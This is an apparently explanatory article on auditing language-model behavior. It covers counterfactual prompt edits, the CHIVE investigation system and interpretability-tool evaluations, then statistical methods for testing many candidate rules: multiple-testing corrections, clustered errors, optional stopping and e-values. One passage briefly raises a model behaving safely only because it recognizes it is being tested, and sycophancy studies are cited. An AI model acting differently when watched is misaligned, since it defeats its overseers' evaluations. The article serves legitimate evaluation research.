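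Choosing better tests also doesn't help if the right rule never comes to mind. In 92% of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it considered at least one rule about the words themselves rather than their meanings, such as a rule about their first letter or number of vowels.

The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any in these two studies, so the success rates may well understate what a current discovery agent can do. But the logic of the games still applies to newer models, since even a very capable agent won't find out about ants if it tests only vertebrates.

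### Changing one feature of a prompt

With a real target model, a good way to find a prompt that falls just outside a rule is to edit one that shows the behavior. Anthropic used this method, called a counterfactual prompt edit, on its whistleblowing scenarios. The experimenter changes only one feature, collects a new batch of answers, and compares how often the behavior occurs before and after. If the rate hardly changes, that feature probably wasn't needed for the behavior in that prompt.

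Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this method in a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which they released in August. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** CHIVE sends each prompt to the target model 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behavior that appears in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question that defines the behavior. The question stays fixed from then on, so the agent can't redefine the behavior to suit its results.
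3. **Investigate.** An agent, also running on Opus 4.6, performs 5 to 15 experiments. For each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new answers, and another model applies the yes/no question to every answer. In the more thorough version, the agent tries to refute the main rival explanations as well as to support its own.
4. **Verify.** An independent judge reads the record of the experiments and scores, from 1 to 10, how well they support the explanation. Investigations need an average of at least 8 over five readings to enter the evaluation data.

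The judge runs separately from the investigator, but it is the same model and may share the investigator's blind spots. An investigation of this kind costs about $2.

One of them concerned a mistake by Google's Gemma 3 27B. A user had asked it to explain some animation code containing a function called randomNum, with two parameters named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually put the top of the range at or near max, as if the names described the limits. The agent tried these edits, among others:

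| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the mistake |
|---|---|
| none | 87% |
| rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| rename only max, to a | 17% |
| rename only min, to offset | 7% |
| rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| remove the surrounding animation code | 93% |
| add a comment on what each parameter does | 73% |
| ask the model to find bugs | 43% |

The agent concluded that the two names together lead Gemma to predict a number between them. The animation code can't be the cause, since the mistake was just as common without it. The result for "upper" and "lower" shows that a rule about the exact words "max" and "min" would be too narrow.

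All these experiments start from a single prompt, so they explain only one instance of a behavior. A rule that parameter names mislead Gemma would also cover other functions, which the agent didn't test. Another investigation did test other prompts, after a target model replaced a user's data with a sine wave when converting code to the programming language MATLAB. The agent found the same behavior with other MATLAB prompts, but never with R or JavaScript.

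Thirty answers give only a rough estimate of how often a behavior occurs. If a behavior occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it, the rates in 30 answers with the edit and 30 without it will still differ by more than 15 percentage points in about a quarter of experiments, though by 50 points or more in only about 1 in 7,000. Karvonen and colleagues therefore count an edit as changing the behavior only if the rate moves by at least 50 points, count it as leaving the behavior unchanged if the rate moves by at most 15, and exclude edits that fall in between.

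Large differences arise by chance much more often in smaller batches. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) used CHIVE to study Qwen3.6-27B with 10 answers per prompt. At that size, if a behavior occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it, the measured rates will still differ by 50 percentage points or more in about 4% of experiments.

### Predicting what an edit will do

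When the true cause of a behavior is unknown, researchers can still test an explanation indirectly, by checking whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do when the input changes. Yanda Chen and colleagues suggested this test in 2023 and called it counterfactual simulatability. "The parameter names mislead Gemma" does well by this standard because it predicts that new names will remove the mistake, while "Gemma was careless" predicts nothing in particular.

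Karvonen and colleagues used this standard to test tools that read a target model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, was given a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Some predictors could also use one of three tools up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words; and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into features with short labels.

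The table gives the results for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts. Each score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that worked than to one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
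| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools gave any predictor an advantage over reading the transcript alone, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated the connection for only 3 of the 479 edits that changed the behavior.

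The autoencoder's descriptions were sometimes misleading. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

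*Would This Change Your Answer?* gives several reasons not to read too much into this result. Somebody could answer every question in the test by running the edit, but developers most need these tools when no such experiment is possible. The same kinds of tools had also helped to find behaviors that researchers had deliberately trained into models. A blog summary with the same title (2026) adds that most of CHIVE's behaviors are simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, and that more sophisticated behavior might leave clearer traces in the activations. The authors advise treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive evidence only.

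In a comment on the forum post *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of its authors says the test was fair but wasn't the setting where he was most optimistic about the tools. He thought they could still have helped, because the decisive feature isn't always obvious from the transcript. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers. Its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

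That example might suggest training models to give better accounts of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of edits, giving each model equal amounts of data about itself and the other. Both improved, but neither predicted its own behavior better than the other model did after the same training. They found no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its behavior, although an earlier study of the same two models, on a narrower task, did find some.

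### Why the written explanations are not the answer key

Each CHIVE investigation produces measured rates and an explanation written by a language model. Karvonen and colleagues use only the rates to decide which predictions are right. They expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or to leave out an important cause.

In the report on randomNum, for example, the agent considered whether Gemma avoided mentioning a bug in order to seem helpful, and marked this idea as refuted. But asking Gemma to find bugs cut the rate of the mistake from 87% to 43%. That 44-point drop is well above the 30 points that count as a change in behavior in the predictors' questions. The measurement may be sound, but "refuted" is too strong a conclusion to draw from it.

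Explanations of this kind can also mislead a capable reader. When the researchers trained target models to write them, the explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but made strong models' predictions worse. The trained models wrote confidently about specific edits and were often wrong.

### When an edit changes more than one thing

Asking Gemma to find bugs might remove a reluctance to criticize the user's code, or it might simply make Gemma read the code more carefully. Either would reduce the mistake, so a reduction wouldn't show which explanation is right.

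Even changing a single word can have this problem. Asked to write a script introduction for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", Gemma invented an elaborate story about the actor's secret charity work. The story disappeared when the agent replaced "Crew" with "Fans". Karvonen and colleagues explain that a crew is a definite group that can receive gifts, while fans are too diffuse. But the crew are also the actor's coworkers, so the edit shows that the word matters but not which of its associations does. To find out, an experimenter could try "Neighbors", since neighbors are a fairly definite group but not coworkers, and several other words for each kind of group.

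A good general remedy is to use several edits that have only the intended feature in common. For example, the randomNum investigation tried different pairs of neutral names that had little in common except that they didn't suggest a range.

CHIVE has some protection against edits that change several things at once. A model compares the original and edited conversations and describes the difference without seeing the result, so the result can't influence the description. The model also flags edits that made several changes. Some of these were deliberate tests of several factors together, and others made accidental changes to long conversations. This check removed about 10% of the proposed edits in the evaluation data. In a separate check, an agent redid each edit using only its description, such as "change the athlete to a musician". About 10% of the redone edits failed to reproduce the original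 result, which can happen when a behavior depends on the exact wording.

Language is especially hard to change by itself. Translating a ratatouille request from English into French may also make it more formal, or replace cups with grams. An experimenter can write several French versions with different levels of formality and keep the units the same in both languages. A request in Spanish can then test whether the effect is specific to French. If the recipe is as long as the French one, the model may be responding to any language other than English, and a rule about French would be too narrow.

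For some of the behaviors that matter most in safety research, researchers may be unable to change one feature of a test without changing another. Suppose a model refrains from harming someone in a test, and researchers suspect it did so only because it recognized the test. The obvious experiment is to make the scenario more realistic and see whether the model causes the harm. But a realistic scenario in which a model has the opportunity to kill someone is extremely hard to build, as the forum post's author notes in a comment. A less dangerous scenario would be easier to make convincing, but it would change the stakes as well as the realism, so the researchers couldn't tell which change had affected the model's behavior.

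## Testing many candidate rules at once

A discovery agent can propose hundreds of rules in one run. A test that works well for one rule lets many false rules through when an experimenter applies it to all of them.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 rules about a target model, and 50 of them are true. The experimenter tests each rule on fresh data and accepts it if its p-value is at most 0.05. Each test has a power of 0.8, so 40 of the 50 true rules pass. Of the 950 false rules, 5% pass by chance, which is about 47. More than half of the accepted rules are therefore false, even though each test was sound. This happens because false rules outnumber true ones 19 to 1 at the start, so even a 5% false positive rate lets through more false rules than true ones.

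### How often a finding is true

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, made this argument about medical research. Let R be the number of true hypotheses tested for each false one, and let α be the p-value threshold. The share of findings that are true is then

power × R / (power × R + α).

A finding is more likely true than false only if power × R is greater than α. In the example, R is 50/950 and power × R is 0.042, which is less than 0.05. If the agent proposed better rules, with 100 true ones among the 1,000, then 80 true rules and 45 false ones would pass.

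The calculation assumes that every rule is either true or false, all true rules are equally easy to detect, analysis and reporting are unbiased, and each rule is tested only once. Ioannidis shows that dropping either of the last two assumptions increases the share of findings that are false. If flexible analysis and selective reporting turn 10% of the failed tests into findings, the list will have 41 true rules and about 138 false ones. If ten teams each test all 1,000 rules on their own data, and people believe any rule that at least one team reports, they will believe all 50 true rules and about 381 false ones.

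Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that more published claims are false than many people suspect, but found the proof partly circular because the model allows no study to provide more than modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his formulas work with any threshold. Both points matter when reading an agent's findings, because the 54% false rate in the example is an average, and a rule with a p-value of 0.0001 is much safer than one with 0.04.

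The share of true rules among the candidates is also a guess, and it differs greatly between agents, as the recipe task showed.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

Researchers commonly measure errors across a set of tests in two ways. The family-wise error rate is the probability of accepting at least one false rule. For ten independent tests of false rules at the 5% level, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false rules among those accepted, with the share counted as zero if no rules are accepted.

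The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, m. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020) give a short proof in *Dealing with multiple testing*. With a threshold of 0.05, each false rule passes with probability at most 0.05/m. There are at most m false rules, so the probability that any of them passes is at most 0.05. The proof doesn't require the tests to be independent.

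The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the FDR. The experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with k × 0.05/m. The procedure accepts every rule up to the last one that meets its limit. Here it is with ten p-values:

| k | p-value | At most 0.05? | Bonferroni: at most 0.005? | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Accepted by Benjamini-Hochberg? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
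| 1 | 0.001 | yes | yes | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | yes | yes | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | yes | no | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | yes | no | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.028 | yes | no | 0.025 | no |
| 6 | 0.041 | yes | no | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.20 | no | no | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.35 | no | no | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.60 | no | no | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.90 | no | no | 0.050 | no |

Six rules pass without correction, two pass Bonferroni, and four pass Benjamini-Hochberg. If the third p-value were 0.017, it would exceed its own limit, but Benjamini-Hochberg would still accept the third rule because the fourth p-value is within its limit.

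The limits come from estimating how many false rules would pass by chance. Accepting every rule with a p-value up to 0.019 admits four rules. If all ten rules were false, about 10 × 0.019 = 0.19 of them would pass this cutoff, which is 4.75% of the four accepted and just under the 5% target. Raising the cutoff to 0.041 admits six rules, but up to 0.41 false ones would be expected, or 6.8% of six. The fifth and sixth rules may well be true, but the procedure leaves them out because including them would push the estimated error rate over the target.

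Both corrections miss more true rules than the uncorrected test. Return to the 1,000 candidates, and suppose that each gets a standard one-sided test with the same amount of data as before. On average, the results are roughly these:

| Method | p-value needed | True rules accepted (of 50) | False rules accepted (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 40 | 47 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.05 | about 0.0006 | 11 | 0.6 |
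| Bonferroni at 0.05 | 0.00005 | 4 | 0.05 |

The experimenter can recover the lost rules by collecting more data. Accepting 40 true rules again takes about 2.2 times as much data per rule with Benjamini-Hochberg and 3.6 times as much with Bonferroni.

### Outputs from the same prompt

All these p-values assume independent observations, but several outputs from one prompt share its topic and wording. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives it as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of outputs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same prompt. Dividing the total number of outputs by the design effect gives the number of independent outputs that would be equally informative.

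Suppose an experimenter tests the ratatouille rule with ten wordings, sends each one ten times in each language, and finds that the French recipe is longer in 62 of the 100 pairs. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 100 pairs provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. Adjusting for this raises the p-value from 0.01 to about 0.11.

Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored 8,830 responses from Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of the truth. The responses came from only 350 prompts, and responses to the same prompt had an estimated correlation of 0.171. The sample therefore provided about as much information as 1,716 independent responses, and confidence intervals calculated as if all 8,830 were independent were about 2.3 times too narrow.

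*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors. A cluster is a group of related observations, such as all the outputs from one prompt. The method starts with the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for every pair of observations in the same cluster. The term is positive when both observations are on the same side of the overall average, so the error bars widen when observations in a cluster tend to fall on the same side. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a test that asks many questions about each passage of text, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages.

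Miller's formulas also show that, for a fixed number of queries, new prompts usually give a more precise estimate than repeated samples. Suppose a behavior's frequency varies evenly from 0% to 100% across prompts. The standard error of the overall frequency is 2.9 percentage points with 300 prompts sent once each, but 5.8 points with 30 prompts sent ten times each.

Clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters, and reports that with 11 to 20, a nominal 5% test gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. Ten wordings of a recipe request are therefore too few, even with clustered standard errors.

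The experimenter must also decide what belongs in a cluster. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts a prompt, its paraphrases and all their outputs in one cluster, which reduces 195 prompt identifiers to 75 clusters in one set of tests. Even prompts that aren't paraphrases can be too similar to count as independent. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) examines this problem in several popular benchmarks.

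Correcting for the number of tests doesn't solve this problem. Abuah (2026), in *TACET*, examined a public ranking of 134 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories. The ranking implies 8,911 claims that one system is better than another. When Abuah treated each task as independent, 6,467 of these claims passed a Bonferroni correction, but none passed when he treated each repository as one cluster. With 12 clusters, no claim could have passed, however large the difference between two systems, because the smallest p-value his test can produce is 2/4,096, or about 0.0005, and Bonferroni requires one below 0.000006. The second result therefore doesn't mean that the systems are equally good.

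Abuah also simulated 2,000 rankings of equally good systems. With a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level, at least one false claim passed in 66% of the rankings when he ignored the clusters and in 1.6% when he accounted for them.

### Candidate rules that overlap

An agent might propose that French recipes are longer for ratatouille, for vegetable stews, and for dishes from Provence. If an experimenter tests these rules on some of the same answers, one unlucky sample can make all three pass.

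If ten false rules are tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 40% when the tests are independent, 5% when all ten are rewordings of one rule tested on the same data, and up to 50% under other kinds of dependence. Bonferroni is valid in every case. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli's stricter version covers any dependence by dividing each limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m for m tests. For ten tests the divisor is 2.93, and only the rule with a p-value of 0.001 in the table of ten would pass. In Abuah's ranking with clustered data, 6,813 claims passed the ordinary version and 2,038 passed the stricter one.

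Overlap also makes the FDR harder to interpret. If a list contains one true rule in 19 different wordings and one unrelated false rule, only 5% of its entries are false, but half of its distinct rules are false.

Pope and colleagues' program proposes a rule for each topic separately, so several rules can describe similar differences. When they compared a Llama model with a version trained on another model's written reasoning, an average of 108 of 135 proposed rules remained significant after Benjamini-Hochberg correction, but many of them overlapped in this way. They therefore score all the rules on a shared set of outputs, group those whose scores rise and fall together, and show a few representative rules.

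The rules also tend to combine several claims. One rule is that the original model digresses, contradicts itself and sometimes endorses problematic statements, while the retrained model reasons step by step and stresses its ethical limits. The test shows that this description helps a judge model distinguish the two, but not that every part of it is true.

An experimenter testing a very large set of candidates may prefer to allow a few errors. Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, uses a sparse autoencoder to test tens of thousands of concepts on a few hundred or a few thousand texts. His method limits the probability of making k or more false discoveries, for a k chosen by the researcher, and works whatever the dependence between the tests.

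### Why the largest effect is too large

Suppose an experimenter tests 100 dishes, with 100 pairs of recipes for each, and the target model is equally likely to make the French recipe in a pair longer or shorter. For the dish where the French recipe is longer most often, it will be longer in about 62 or 63 pairs on average. An experimenter who reports only that dish will say the French recipe is longer more than 60% of the time, when the true rate is 50%.

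Selection also exaggerates real effects. With 20 pairs, a dish needs at least 15 longer French recipes to pass at the 5% level. If the true share is 60%, the observed share averages 78% in the experiments where the dish passes, because results near the true share, such as 12 or 13 longer French recipes, fail the test. The exaggeration is much smaller with 100 pairs, where the average among passing experiments is 63%.

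This effect is called the winner's curse. An experimenter can avoid it by using the first experiment to choose the dish and a second one to estimate the size of the tendency.

### Proposing and testing on the same data

The p-value applies to a rule that the experimenter fixed before seeing the data. If an agent searches 100 dishes, picks one whose French recipe was longer in 62 of 100 pairs, and calculates p from those same pairs, it will get 0.01. But even if no dish has a real tendency either way, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of the 100 dishes will reach 62.

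An experimenter who knows there were 100 dishes can correct for that number. The same correction isn't possible when a language model reads 20 answers and describes a pattern, because nobody knows how many other patterns it could have described.

Abuah compares two clinical trials that each report a benefit in a subgroup of patients. The first subgroup is patients over 65, whom the researchers could identify before treatment began, and the second is patients who responded to the treatment. The second trial's p-value is meaningless, even if it is identical to the first's, because the researchers used the outcome to choose the patients.

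The remedy is to propose rules from one part of the data and test them on the other, as Zhong and colleagues did in 2023. The rules then don't depend on the test data, so each p-value is valid. The correction for multiple testing also has to cover fewer rules, because it applies only to those that are tested. If the agent uses the first part to narrow 1,000 candidates to 20, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025 instead of 0.00005.

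The outputs have to be split by prompt. Suppose one French request asks for a "detailed" recipe, so all ten answers to it are long. If five of those answers go into each part, the agent may infer from the first part that French requests get longer recipes, and the second part will seem to confirm it. Pope and colleagues therefore keep all the outputs from a prompt in the same part. Paraphrases of a prompt should stay together for the same reason.

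Splitting the data leaves fewer queries for finding rules, because some must be set aside for testing. Madras and colleagues used half of each agent's queries to propose rules and half for new tests. They then applied a version of Benjamini-Hochberg that is valid however much the rules overlap. It uses e-values, which measure evidence against the null hypothesis. Without statistical tests, the agents' false discovery rates ranged from about 40% to nearly 100%. The procedure lowered them to around the 10% target, but the agents found 36% fewer true rules on average with the same number of queries.

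The test data can serve this purpose only once. If the agent revises a rule after seeing the results, it needs new data to test the revision.

### The case against routine correction

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman rejected these corrections in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990) because reducing false positives makes researchers miss more real effects. He also objected to the assumption behind routine correction, the "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe. He argued that science assumes nature follows regular laws, and that scientists shouldn't penalize themselves for exploring leads that may turn out to be wrong.

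Part of this objection is mathematically wrong. Frane points out in a reply to Rothman that the Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate even when only some of the null hypotheses are true, so the experimenter doesn't have to believe that all 1,000 rules are false.

A harder problem is deciding which tests to count together. Pawitan and Sjölander describe a cancer drug study that measured ten patient characteristics. The best result, for a score of how well patients function, had a p-value of 0.007, which a Bonferroni correction raises to 0.07. If another group of researchers received only that score, they would run one test and could report a significant effect from the same data. An agent's user has the same problem, because the relevant set could be all the rules from one run, all the runs that week, or every run by every team studying the model. There is no mathematical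 answer, so the user should choose the set before seeing the results and report the choice.

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that hardly any effect in social science is exactly zero, so it makes little sense to worry about mistaking a zero for an effect. They are more concerned about getting an effect's direction wrong or badly misjudging its size. Their solution is partial pooling, which estimates all the effects together and moves each estimate toward the overall average, with noisy estimates moving the most.

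In the simplest version, the new estimate is a weighted average of the group's own result and the overall average. The weights are one over the squared standard error of the result and one over the variance of the true effects. Suppose that, across many dishes, the true share of longer French recipes averages 50% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. One dish has an observed share of 62% with a standard error of 5 points. Partial pooling gives

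(50/3² + 62/5²) / (1/3² + 1/5²) = 53%.

If the true differences between dishes were larger, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate would be 60%. An ordinary correction would leave the estimate at 62% and only require stronger evidence.

Gelman and colleagues applied partial pooling to an experiment on test coaching in eight schools, which reduced the largest estimated effect from 28 points to 11. They also simulated 1,000 such experiments with small differences between schools. Of the ordinary comparisons between two schools, 7% were statistically significant, but only 63% of those had the right direction. With partial pooling, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right direction.

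### When a machine proposes the rules

Both objections are weaker when a machine proposes hundreds of rules. Rothman's advice suits a field where good leads are scarce. Pawitan and Sjölander contrast that situation with genetics, where researchers from the 1980s to the early 2000s tested genes they thought promising and few of the findings replicated. Once a single study could test a million genetic variants, geneticists adopted a threshold of 0.00000005, the Bonferroni threshold for a million tests. They accepted missing real effects because they had already wasted so much work on false ones. Discovery agents also produce leads cheaply. Pope and colleagues paid about nine cents to generate and test each rule, so the time people spend following up on a rule is likely to cost far more.

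Gelman and colleagues themselves say that FDR methods may make sense in genetics, where a few real effects lie among a vast number of zeros. Rules from a language model can be similar, since it can easily propose patterns that have no basis in the target model's behavior. Partial pooling also requires comparable effects, or a model of how they differ. It works naturally when the same question is asked about 100 dishes, but it is much harder to apply to a list that mixes recipe length, flattery and refusals, because there is no obvious average to move the estimates toward.

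A null hypothesis of exactly zero effect is still open to criticism, because with enough data, a difference too small to matter will be statistically significant after any correction for multiple testing. This would happen, for example, with a dish whose French recipe is longer in 50.5% of pairs. An experimenter who cares only about larger tendencies can instead test whether the share is above 55%.

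The acceptable FDR depends on how the list of rules will be used. An auditor looking for dangerous behavior might accept an FDR of 30% if someone will retest every rule before acting on it, since missing a real danger could be much worse than checking a few false leads. A developer who publishes the list as a description of its model should aim for a much lower FDR, because most readers won't retest the rules.

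## When each result decides the next experiment

Testing a rule on fresh data ensures that the answers that suggested the rule don't also count as evidence for it. But a discovery agent usually looks at each result, then collects more answers, revises the rule or drops it. An ordinary p-value is valid only if the experimenter fixed the rule and the amount of data beforehand.

### Stopping when the result looks good

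Suppose an experimenter plans to compare 20 pairs of ratatouille recipes, and the target model has no tendency to make either recipe in a pair longer. If the experimenter tests once, after all 20 pairs, a positive result requires the French recipe to be longer in at least 15 of them, which happens by chance 2.1% of the time. If the experimenter instead calculates p after every pair and stops as soon as it is at most 0.05, the French recipe only has to be longer in all of the first 5 pairs, 7 of the first 8, or 9 of the first 11, for example. The chance of a false positive by the twentieth pair is then 9.9%.

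This is called optional stopping. If the number of pairs has no limit, the experimenter is certain to reach p = 0.05 eventually, because a random count that runs long enough will drift past any fixed number of standard deviations. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) links much of the recent reproducibility crisis in science to the misuse of p-values in such situations.

If a discovery agent keeps running queries on each rule that looks promising and reports the rule as soon as p falls below 0.05, it will report many false rules, even though every p-value is calculated correctly.

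### Choosing the next rule after seeing the last result

An agent can also infer a spurious rule from a fixed amount of data if earlier results on that data influence which rule it tests next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and held out half of them. The simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and a size of at least 0.01 in each. It then took the 500 of these with the strongest correlations in the half that was not held out and combined them into a predictor.

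No predictor can average more than 50% accuracy on random labels, yet this one scored over 63% on both halves. Each chosen attribute had a chance correlation of about 0.015 with the held-out labels. One such attribute would give about 50.6% accuracy, but combining 500 of them produced the much higher score. The analyst had used the held-out data to choose the attributes, so it was no longer a fair test of the predictor.

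Collecting new data for every test would solve the problem. Dwork and colleagues wanted a method for when that is impossible. Their program, Thresholdout, lets the analyst study the first half freely but keeps the held-out half locked away. For each rule the analyst proposes, it does the following:

1. It calculates the rule's score on both halves, for instance the share of pairs in which the French recipe is longer.
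2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, it returns the score from the first half. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and subtracts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so no single record has much influence on the answers. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. When the researchers made 20 attributes informative, the analyst could still find a good predictor.

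The core idea is to limit how much the analyst learns about the held-out data. Dwork and colleagues' simplest argument for this is based on counting. Ten yes/no answers can form at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, so there are at most 1,024 rules the analyst could propose next. If each rule has at most a 0.00001 probability of passing by chance, the probability that the proposed rule is a false positive is at most about 1%.

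Thresholdout's guarantee requires far more data than testing rules fixed in advance. Suppose an experimenter wants to score 100 rules to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence that all the scores are that accurate. If the rules are fixed in advance, a standard bound requires about 415 held-out answers. If each rule may depend on earlier results, and up to ten may fail the comparison, the constants in the Thresholdout theorem require about 14 million. The researchers say that the settings in their proof aren't meant for direct use. The looser settings in their own experiment worked, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

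Someone studying an AI model can usually get new data by sending more prompts. As Madras and colleagues point out, the limit is the number of queries rather than the size of a fixed dataset. The experimenter needs a way to combine evidence from successive batches without deciding in advance how many there will be.

### E-values as bets

An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence against a null hypothesis. Its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. It can be thought of as the money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting against the hypothesis at odds that would be fair or unfavorable if it were true. The more money the gambler ends up with, the stronger the evidence against the hypothesis.

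The null hypothesis here is that the French recipe is longer in at most half of all pairs. Before each pair, the gambler bets 20% of the money, at even odds, that the French recipe will be longer. A win multiplies the money by 1.2, and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If French recipes are longer exactly half the time, the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler can't expect a profit. After 62 wins and 38 losses, the gambler has 1.2⁶² × 0.8³⁸ = $16.85, and the e-value is 16.85.

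If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1/20. In general, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. The experimenter can therefore check the total after every pair, stop if it reaches $20, and still have a false positive rate of at most 5%.

This flexibility makes it harder to reach significance. A single planned test of the same 62 pairs out of 100 gives p = 0.01, which easily passes at the 5% level. The e-value of 16.85 doesn't pass, unless the balance reached $20 at some earlier point. But the experimenter can continue, and if another 100 pairs go the same way, the balance is multiplied by 16.85 again and reaches about $284.

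E-values from successive experiments are multiplied because the gambler bets all the money from earlier rounds on the next one. The product is valid if each new e-value has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given all the earlier results. Fresh queries to an unchanging target model can meet this condition. Multiplying p-values doesn't produce a valid p-value. Two independent tests that each give p = 0.2 have a product of 0.04, but a product that small occurs about 17% of the time when both null hypotheses are true.

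Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, see a practical advantage in e-values when several teams study the same question. A moderate e-value of 3 from one experiment can go straight into the next. A p-value of 0.1 is hard to reuse, and researchers may discard it.

### Turning p-values into e-values

Most statistical tests produce p-values, so discovery agents need a conversion. A common one is

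E = κp^(κ−1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the experimenter chooses in advance. With κ = 0.5, this is 0.5 divided by the square root of p:

| p-value | e-value with κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 50 |

A smaller κ is a more aggressive bet. With κ = 0.2, a p-value of 0.0001 gives an e-value of 317 instead of 50, but a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.35 instead of 0.71.

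The simpler formula 1/p does not give a valid e-value, because its average under a true null hypothesis is infinite. According to *E-values* (2019), a formula that decreases as p grows converts p-values to valid e-values exactly when the area under its curve from 0 to 1 is at most 1. The area for κp^(κ−1) is exactly 1. In the other direction, 1/E is always a valid p-value, and no other conversion does better. Converting there and back therefore weakens the evidence a lot. For example, a p-value of 0.0001 becomes an e-value of 50, which becomes a p-value of 0.02.

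### Many rules at once: the e-BH procedure

E-values let an experimenter check the evidence for one rule repeatedly. For a list of rules, Wang and Ramdas adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure into e-BH. The experimenter sorts the e-values of K candidate rules from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(kα), and accepts the top k rules. This keeps the false discovery rate (FDR) at or below α.

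Suppose ten candidates have e-values of 240, 60, 30, 5 and six values near zero, and α is 0.1:

| k | e-value | Needed with 10 candidates | Needed with 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 100 | 500 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 250 |
| 3 | 30 | 33.3 | 166.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | 125 |

If the experimenter declared ten candidates in advance, two rules pass. If the experimenter declared 50 and tested only these ten, the other 40 count as zeros and no rule passes.

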